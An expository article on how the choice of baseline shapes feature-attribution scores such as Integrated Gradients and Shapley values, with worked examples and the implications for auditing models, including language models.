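# Reference baselines in feature attribution and their effect on model audits

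## What an attribution score is and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. Features can be the pixels of an image, the entries on a loan application or the words of a prompt. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. Developers use these scores to debug models. Auditors, who check models on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public, use them to see whether a model decided on acceptable grounds. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a loan model whose scores measure how much each entry influenced the decision on one applicant.

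Attribution requires the model's output to be a single number, which it then divides among the features. This number is the model score, f(x), where x is the input. A language model produces text one piece at a time, so its score is usually the logit or the probability of one possible next piece. The logit is the raw value the model computes for each candidate, and a standard formula turns the logits of all candidates into probabilities. When a model must choose between two answers, the difference between their logits is a natural score. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a study of whether models can tell a test from real use, had two Phi-3 models label texts "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and attributed the difference between those two logits.

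The choice of which score to explain already affects the result. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the same generated words using their logit, log-probability and probability in turn. Across 120 questions, the rank correlations between the three rankings of the prompt's parts were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

How much a word mattered to a model's output depends on what the input is compared with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces this to the way people ordinarily assign blame. When they hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they implicitly compare it with a case where the cause was absent. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that current neural network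 architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining, so the analyst has to replace it with some other value. That value is itself a possible input, and a black patch meant to represent "no information" looks exactly like a black patch that was really in the photograph. Deleting a word from a text causes a similar problem, because what remains is another text with its own meaning.

The baseline, x′, is the reference input that holds these stand-in values. An attribution score is a share of the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

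The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value. It needs no baseline, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the score. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has the larger gradient, because an extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining the $115,000 requires comparing it with a baseline, in this case having invested nothing.

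Gradients are also zero where a model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on the gradient alone is zero too, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

### Two ways to divide the difference

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Draw a straight line from x′ to x. At each point on it, measure how steeply the score responds to feature i. Average those slopes, then multiply by the distance that feature i travelled:

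IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the levelling-off example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole rise.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the people who earned it. Applied to a model, it starts with every feature at its baseline value and switches the features to their real values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score at the moment of its own switch. That change can depend on which features went before, so the method averages over every possible order. Write v(S) for the model score when the features in a set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values, and d for the number of features. Then

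φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley; other versions define an absent feature differently. It needs no gradients, but it is expensive. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit of exact computation at about 20 features, fewer than the words in most prompts. Beyond that, analysts sample orders at random.

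Both methods have a property called completeness: the scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′). With one feature it is easy to see why. Integrated Gradients then adds up the slope of f over every small step from x′ to x, and slope times step length is the height gained on that step. All the small gains together make the full climb,

(x − x′) ∫₀¹ f′(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα = f(x) − f(x′)

which is the fundamental theorem of calculus. With several features, the gain on each small step is the sum of the features' separate gains, so the total still comes out right. For the Shapley value the argument is shorter still. Any order of switching begins at f(x′) and ends at f(x), so the changes along the way must sum to the difference, and so must their average.

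Software cannot take infinitely many steps, so it computes Integrated Gradients at a limited number of points along the line. The residual is the gap between the sum of the computed attribution scores and the change in the model's output, f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the residual within 5%, and they advise developers to check it. The check is useful because the residual can be much larger. Nguyen tested a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and found a median residual of 56% of the output change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The model kept switching sub-networks along the line, and each switch caused a jump in the output that the gradients don't capture.

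Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the parts of the input. Suppose that a model's score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The score rises from 0 to 1, but changing either number alone would leave it at 0. This is an interaction, an effect that two parts of the input have only together. Integrated Gradients gives the whole point to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

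### One input, two baselines

Attributions can depend on the baseline even when features don't interact. For example, the model f = 3a + 2b outputs 22 at a = 4, b = 5. Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature its coefficient multiplied by the result of subtracting its baseline value from its input value.

| Baseline (a, b) | Score at the baseline | Difference to explain | Credit to a | Credit to b |
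|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| (4, 1) | 14 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows add up exactly, although a gets the largest share in the upper row and nothing in the lower row, where b gets everything. Neither row contains an error, so checking the arithmetic cannot show which one to use. Suppose (0, 0) is an empty application and (4, 1) is last year's application from the same person. The upper row then explains why the score is 22 rather than zero, and the lower row explains why the score rose since last year, which a cannot explain because its value did not change.

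An analyst who scores each feature in a linear model by multiplying its coefficient by its value is also using a baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this common method implicitly compares each value with zero, and that what zero represents can be an arbitrary choice of coding. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0. If the data code men as 1, and the coefficients are adjusted to keep every prediction the same, his gender gets −10. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore clear the model under the first coding and flag it under the second.

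### Tokens, embeddings and attribution mass

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into an embedding, a learned list of often thousands of numbers. Integrated Gradients needs inputs that can change gradually, so analysts run it on the embeddings and then add up the scores within each embedding to get one score per token.

The baseline is now a whole set of embeddings, and studies choose it differently. *Evaluation Awareness* set every embedding to zero and used 50 points along the line. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, kept the chat template's tokens, replaced the user's words with a padding token, and replaced the picture with a black one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options. *FRInGe* (2026) says the baseline "is not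 a benign implementation detail", and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) says it determines what the attribution measures.

To compare groups of tokens, analysts often report attribution mass, which is a group's share of the total absolute score. Three tokens with scores of 5, −4 and 1 have shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, although the scores themselves sum to only 2. Shares add up to 100% whatever the model does, so the total is not evidence about the model. Nguyen measured these shares on short factual questions, using a zero baseline. The question had 25% of the mass, the words the model had already generated 29%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) 10%, and the tokens of the chat template 36%. Much of the template's share was on a marker for the start of the text. The marker has no content, and its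 large share does not show that it determined a similar fraction of the answer.

### Task evidence, prompt scaffold and reliance

In an audit of a language model, the most important division is usually between task evidence and the prompt scaffold. Task evidence is the part of the prompt that the decision is supposed to be based on. The prompt scaffold is the rest of the prompt: system prompt, instructions, template wording and special tokens. The table shows a short screening prompt, modelled on one in *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), with an invented interview.

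| Part | Wording | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Template | markers for the start and end of the user's message | scaffold |
| Introduction | Here is an interview with a participant. | scaffold |
| Transcript | I wake at four most nights. I've stopped calling my friends. | task evidence |
| Task | Decide from the interview whether this person is depressed. | scaffold |
| Answer format | Reply DEPRESSION or CONTROL. | scaffold |

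The natural model score here is the logit of DEPRESSION minus the logit of CONTROL. The auditor wants to know whether the model relies on the transcript or on the wording around it to produce this score. A model relies on a part of the prompt if changing that part, with the rest held fixed, would change its output.

Even in the linear example, the model can rely on a feature whose attribution score is zero. With the baseline (4, 1), the feature a scored zero only because it had the same value in the input and the baseline. Raising a by one still adds 3 to the output, more than raising b by one would add.

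Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on part of its input by changing that part. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) built every prompt from an instruction line, the task input, a format rule and an answer cue, and varied only the instruction line, so that any change in a model's behaviour on a given item came from the instruction. The results of such a test apply only to the changes researchers tried.

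Reliance on the scaffold is not a fault in itself. Without the task line, the model in the table would have no reason to write DEPRESSION or CONTROL at all, and operators, the people who deploy a model, write instructions because they want them to have an effect. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), models filled in an eight-item depression questionnaire from interview transcripts. One instruction limited the ratings to what the participant explicitly reports, and an operator who adds that line presumably wants lower ratings where the transcript only hints at a symptom. Another prompt reversed the answer key, so that A stood for "nearly every day" and D for "not at all". For a severe symptom, a model should then switch from D to A. That switch is the right kind of reliance on the scaffold, but a change in the severity of the ratings would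 be a problem. A single figure for "the instructions" is therefore of little use to an auditor, who has to ask which instructions the output depends on, and how much.

Whether attribution scores can help with that depends on the baseline, and researchers hold four main views of it. Sundararajan and colleagues favour a blank input that carries no signal, such as a black image or all-zero embeddings, though researchers dispute whether language models treat blanks as missing text. Others distrust any single baseline and average the scores over many baselines drawn from real data, an approach that *FRInGe* traces to Expected Gradients. Sarpong and Commey regard attributions from different baselines as valid answers to different questions, so the right baseline depends on the question. Sceptics doubt that the scores can establish that a model relies on a feature, whatever the baseline. They can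 cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues which, in Nguyen's summary, proves that complete and linear methods can fail to beat random guessing at tasks such as finding a spurious feature.

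## The case for a blank input as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the baseline should be an input in which nothing is present, because people judge a cause by imagining it absent. They propose a black image for photographs and an all-zero embedding for text, although no word has that embedding.

Proponents of a blank baseline also want its score to be near zero. By completeness, the attributions then sum to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. This is convenient when the model's numerical output matters, not just the winning label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from customers' credit data.

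A baseline should carry no signal, as well as score near zero, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input. Some images that score zero are full of content. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If this image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions could show traces of the microscope. Random noise also carries no signal, though Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black image may give cleaner pictures of edges.

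Blank baselines have helped researchers find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline to examine a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and found that the name "charles" pushed it towards "yes/no". In a chemistry model, they found that several atoms in one molecule had identical attribution scores despite having different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture.

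### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

These findings are anecdotal, and Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method is right. If an analyst alters the highest-scored pixels and the model's output falls, the pixels may have mattered, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image, so they argued from axioms, properties that any attribution method should have.

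| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature that the model's function does not depend on gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
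| Completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |

Plain gradients fail the first axiom, since they are zero wherever the output has levelled off. Implementation invariance excludes some methods that do use a baseline. Consider two networks that compute

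ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The two always give the same output, and at the input (3, 1) it is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. An auditor using DeepLIFT could therefore reach different findings about two models that behave identically.

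Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients. It is a path method, meaning that it adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and the attributions can depend on the path. Suppose the score is x₁ × x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If x₁ rises first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if x₂ rises first. Along the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, each gets half. The researchers claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule about irrelevant features, and that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged one exception, the Shapley value, which averages over many paths and satisfies all the axioms too.

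### Later corrections

Both steps had gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues took the first from Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. In cost sharing, greater demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a model's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem does not carry over and that the claim is false as stated.

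Paths that double back can give a feature a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. In the x₁ × x₂ example, suppose the path goes once around the edge of the square, raising x₁ first, and then takes the diagonal. The attributions become −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. They still sum to 1, and the method still satisfies the four axioms in the first step. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their real ones. The methods that satisfy all five axioms are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this class.

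The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. It requires a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but does not constrain the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed a method that follows a straight line in the first case and a curve in most others. They admit that the method is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

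In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) closed this gap with an axiom that attributions should not depend on the units of the features. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input, the baseline and the model should not change the attributions. Among paths along which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

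Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that Integrated Gradients is the unique method satisfying other sets of axioms, one of which concerns how to split a product of powers. Suppose a score is the hundredth power of one feature's distance from its baseline, multiplied by a second feature's distance, and both distances are 2. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the total, and the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients split fairer, but they think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method" and expect other axioms to favour other methods in other settings. The uniqueness claim therefore holds for people who accept the extra axioms.

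Even the corrected theorems do not help with choosing a baseline, because they take x′ as given and only describe how to divide f(x) − f(x′). In the earlier example of f = 3a + 2b, Integrated Gradients satisfies every axiom with either baseline, though a gets the most credit with one and none with the other. It would also satisfy them with the doctored microscope. The advice to use a blank, near-zero baseline rests on the argument about blame, so an auditor who cites the axioms to justify using Integrated Gradients still needs a separate reason for the choice of baseline.

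### Black pixels

The main objection to a blank baseline is that Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to any feature whose real value equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the ones the model relies on. The Shapley value has the same problem, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

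Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar receives no attribution for the high risk score.

Defenders of a blank baseline can argue that it represents absence, and that an absent feature should get no credit. This holds for money, since zero dollars means nothing was invested, but not for pixels or blood sugar, where the value used to represent absence can also be a real observation.

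Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a black photograph, like noise, is a statistical outlier for most image models. They suspect that no single baseline can serve every input while staying close to real data.

### Comparing other blanks

A baseline of any single colour has the black-pixel problem for objects of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues looked at other ways to represent a missing image. They used Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

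| Baseline | Why it might help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input | Every pixel differs from its baseline value | It contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy of the input | Blur matches how people picture missing detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform random noise | It favours no colour | Some pixels match the input by chance and get almost no credit |
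| The input plus Gaussian noise | The amount of noise is adjustable | Chance matches occur here too |

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches, at the price of having to choose what to draw them from.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the top-ranked ones with either an average value or a blurred version, and measured how far the logit of the correct class fell. A steeper fall counted in favour of the baseline. They included a random ranking as a control. Uniform noise and real training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also blurred the pixels.

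That last result makes the whole ranking hard to interpret. A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes with something, and it may favour baselines that resemble the replacement. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do better still as a baseline if the test also replaced pixels with uniform noise. Goh and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scored regions with uniform random values. On one of their two networks, the area under the falling score curve (lower is better) was 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.51 with a single noise baseline. The other network showed a similar gap. Noise clearly beat black, but the test also replaced pixels with noise, so the result can't show that noise is the better baseline in general.

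In a second comparison, Sturmfels and colleagues found the centre of mass of each attribution map and replaced a box around it. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise. The researchers suggest this is because objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so even a random map has its centre in roughly the right place.

Both tests also run the network on altered photographs unlike those in its training data, so the score may fall because information was lost or merely because the image is unusual. The tests can show that a baseline's attributions are no better than a random ranking, but they can't determine which baseline correctly represents absence. Sturmfels and colleagues conclude without naming a best baseline.

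People also can't reliably choose a baseline by looking at the maps. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a neat outline of the digit, and a person choosing by eye would probably have picked it. Attributions that used real training images as baselines highlighted the corner instead, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it.

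### Shifting the input

A blank baseline also depends on how the data encode blankness. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. To make up for the shift, they changed a constant in each neuron of the first layer. If a neuron in the first network computes w·x + b, and the shift adds m to the input, the matching neuron in the second computes

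w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

From there on the two networks are identical. They give the same output for every digit and have the same gradients.

With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for two networks whose input pixel values differ by a shift. Zero means black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's, so the black background gets no credit in the first and the white pen strokes get none in the second. Setting the baseline to the darkest pixel value in the data solves this, because the baseline is then black for both networks.

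Kindermans and colleagues also found shifts that the darkest-pixel baseline does not correct for. They added a faint hand-drawn cat to every image, rather than subtracting the same amount everywhere, and again adjusted the first layer to cancel the change. The outputs stayed the same, but the attributions for a digit now visibly contained a cat with both the black and zero baselines. A uniform baseline has no cat in it, so the cat remains in x − x′ and receives attribution.

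An analyst who knows about the shift can restore the original attributions by adding the cat to the baseline as well, which returns x − x′ to its earlier value. The axiom about units follows the same principle, since input and baseline convert together. The demonstration therefore shows the danger of specifying a baseline as a number, such as zero, without checking what that number stands for in the model's coding. The earlier example of men coded as 0 or 1 involved the same mistake. Neither is evidence against Integrated Gradients with a baseline that keeps its meaning.

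Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data before computing attributions. This would remove shifts like these, but they warn that it won't protect against every transformation. They also point out that a person can see a cat in a heat map, but nobody knows how to spot the equivalent in a language or audio model.

### Checks and guidelines

The easiest safeguard is to run the model on the baseline and check the score. This shows whether the model confidently assigns a supposedly blank input to a class. It doesn't detect the doctored microscope, and a black baseline that passes the check still gives black pixels no attribution.

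Whether a near-zero score indicates a blank input also depends on the kind of score. When a model chooses among 1,000 labels, an empty image should produce a probability near zero for any given label. With only two labels, however, a probability near zero for one means near certainty about the other. In the depression screening described earlier, a baseline with almost no probability of DEPRESSION would therefore be a clear case of CONTROL rather than a blank input. If the score is instead the difference between the two logits, zero means that the model favours neither label.

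An analyst can address the black-pixel problem by choosing a baseline colour that the image does not contain. With a bright green baseline, for example, no pixel in a photograph of a blackbird is at a distance of exactly zero from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a tutorial that averages the results from a black and a white baseline, which has a similar effect. But pixels close to the chosen colour still have small distances and tend to get little credit. The right colour also varies between photographs, so their attributions no longer share a baseline. The model may not treat a green rectangle as empty either, so the analyst has to check the model's score for it again.

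*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for models with two classes. It recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The baseline should lie within the range of the real data. It should also be the boundary point closest to the input, because a path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from unrelated parts of it.

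The search used by Morasso and colleagues starts at one example and steps towards a randomly chosen example of the class to which the model currently assigns the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating the search gives many boundary points, and the analyst takes the nearest. On two datasets with two features each, the boundary it found matched the one from an exact method. The hardest test used simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information about the class. The study used no real data and tested only Integrated Gradients.

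In tests of boundary baselines, the nearest boundary point produced only positive attributions, while more distant ones produced a mixture of signs. This is largely a result of geometry, though advocates of boundary baselines count it as a success. The shortest path from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient, so the change in each feature and the slope for that feature tend to have the same sign, and their product is positive. Real inputs often also contain evidence against the model's answer. Ancona and colleagues found pixels in handwritten digits whose removal raised the score of the predicted class. An auditor who saw only positive attributions could miss such evidence.

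Under the guidelines, the baseline is also no longer blank. The closest undecided input to a photograph of a blackbird is a very similar image that still shows most of the bird. Comparing the two can show what moves the model towards "blackbird", but any part of the bird that appears in both images gets no credit, just as black pixels get none from a black baseline.

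## The case for baselines drawn from data

Any single baseline, whether a black image, a bright green one or one on the decision boundary, hides whatever it shares with the input under study. Some researchers conclude that no single input is neutral. They treat a missing feature as one whose value the analyst does not know, so the natural replacement is another value it could plausibly have had. There are usually many such values, so the analyst computes attributions from many baselines drawn from real data and averages them.

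An all-zero baseline causes the same problem in particle physics as in medical data. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* that a rotation angle of zero is a specific direction, that some quantities can never be zero, and that a list of zeros generally doesn't describe any physical object.

### Expected Gradients

The best-known method of this kind is Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It has three steps:

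1. Draw an example x′ at random from the training data.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients for the input x, with x′ as the baseline.
3. Repeat with other examples, and average the scores that each feature received.

In symbols,

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ]

where E is the average over random choices of both x′ and α. The formula allows a shortcut. Software doesn't have to follow the whole line from every baseline. It can draw one baseline and one random point on the line, take a single gradient there, and average over many such draws. Erion and colleagues needed this speed because they computed attributions while training a model, in order to penalise patterns they did not want.

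Averaging over baselines keeps f(x) the same but replaces f(x′) with the average prediction over the data, so completeness now means that the scores sum to f(x) minus that average. We can illustrate this with three past applicants as baselines for the earlier model f = 3a + 2b, which outputs 22 at a = 4, b = 5.

| Baseline (a, b) | Score at the baseline | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|
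| (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| (4, 1) | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| (2, 5) | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The two averaged credits sum to 12, which is 22 − 10. The second baseline hides a and the third hides b, but the average hides neither. Similarly, a black pixel gets credit if some of the baseline photographs are not black at that spot. The patient's blood sugar of zero in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* would also get a large attribution, because other patients have higher readings.

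However, baselines drawn from data have a different blind spot. In a linear model, a feature gets zero attribution when its value equals the average in the data, so an applicant with an average income gets no credit or blame for it, however heavily the model weights income. A feature that has the same value in every example, including the input, gets zero attribution in any model.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks that used synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17, usually by a few per cent or less. The benchmarks filled in hidden features with averages, resampled values or estimates from the other features. These replacements come from the data, as do the baselines of Expected Gradients, so the benchmarks may have favoured that method, just as noise-based deletion tests may favour noise baselines.

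Averaging also requires choosing which data to draw from. Bardhan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary "background" collisions, and used 200 background collisions as baselines, about 20 from each of ten physical processes. To test the resulting feature ranking, they retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With fewer than about 15 features, it was more accurate than a network retrained on the same number of top features from an all-zero baseline. The features ranked highest with the averaged baselines were therefore more informative, although a retrained network may use them differently from the original.

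Bardhan and colleagues then weighted the ten processes by how often they occur instead of counting them equally. The masses of certain jets, which are sprays of particles, dropped from among the top five features to much lower ranks. The researchers had changed only the mix of baselines and kept the same network and collisions under study.

### Drawing missing features with or without the known ones

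Shapley values require the model's score when some features have their real values and others are missing, so the analyst must also choose how to fill in the missing ones. The analyst can draw them from the data without regard to the known features, which gives interventional (or marginal) Shapley values, or only from cases that match the known features, which gives conditional (or observational) Shapley values. In both versions, the values sum to f(x) minus the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

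Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a score of 1 if they live in a certain district and 0 if they don't, so that f = x₁. A second feature, x₂, records whether the applicant belongs to a minority group, and the model ignores it. Half of all applicants live in the district. All of them belong to the group, and nobody outside the district does. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the expected scores are:

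| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| District only | 1 | 1 |
| Group only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Knowing the group doesn't help the analyst predict the score if the missing district is drawn at random from all applicants, but if it is drawn only from members of the group, the score is always 1 because they all live in the district.

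The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can become known. When the group comes first, the expected score stays at ½ in the interventional version but rises from ½ to 1 in the conditional one. When the group comes second, it doesn't change the expected score in either version. The group therefore gets 0 in the interventional version and ¼ in the conditional one, while the district gets ½ and ¼. The credits sum to ½ in both versions, as completeness requires, but the conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The group would get less credit in that version if the correlation were weaker, for example 0.15 if 80% of the group lived in the district.

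### The dispute over ignored features

The numbers in this example come from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who defend interventional values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values that software receives as input. A person's district and group membership may influence each other or share a cause, but the software's inputs are causes of its output, and an analyst can set any of them at will. To find the effect of setting some inputs, the analyst should draw the others from their usual distribution, regardless of the values just set. This requires no theory about how the characteristics affect each other in the world.

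SHAP is a widely used software package for Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined missing features conditionally in 2017 but drew them independently as an approximation because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the package by making it follow the definition more closely.

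Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional values because they credit features that a model never uses. They point out that the many versions of the Shapley value give very different results. An analyst therefore can't use the theorem that makes the Shapley value unique to choose between versions.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to interventional values. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is either 1 or 2, independently of the other. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 10%. At the input (2, 2), x₁ gets 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.9, although the model treats the two identically. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense, because the rarer value contributes more to the difference from the average. That is a fair defence if the question is why this case is unusual, but it also implies that the scores describe the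 population as well as the model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that explanations should stay close to real data and respect how features depend on each other. Interventional draws can combine values that never occur together. In the lending example, they include members of the minority group who live outside the district, although all of them live inside it. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, adds that a model's output on implausible combinations "holds little practical relevance". The simple model f = x₁ gives sensible outputs for such combinations, but a neural network may not.

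The objection also applies to Expected Gradients. Its baselines are real data, but the points between a baseline and the input may not be realistic. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. Expected Gradients still assigns zero attribution to any feature that has no effect on the model's output, because the gradient for that feature is zero everywhere.

A practical drawback of conditional values is that the analyst must estimate how every set of missing features depends on every set of known ones, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions. The approach still has many supporters, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard.

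### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over correlated features that carry the same information.

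To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features, in order of rank, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to the average. The experiment confirms that interventional values describe the effect of changing an input in a linear model, but it does not test whether they do so in more complicated models.

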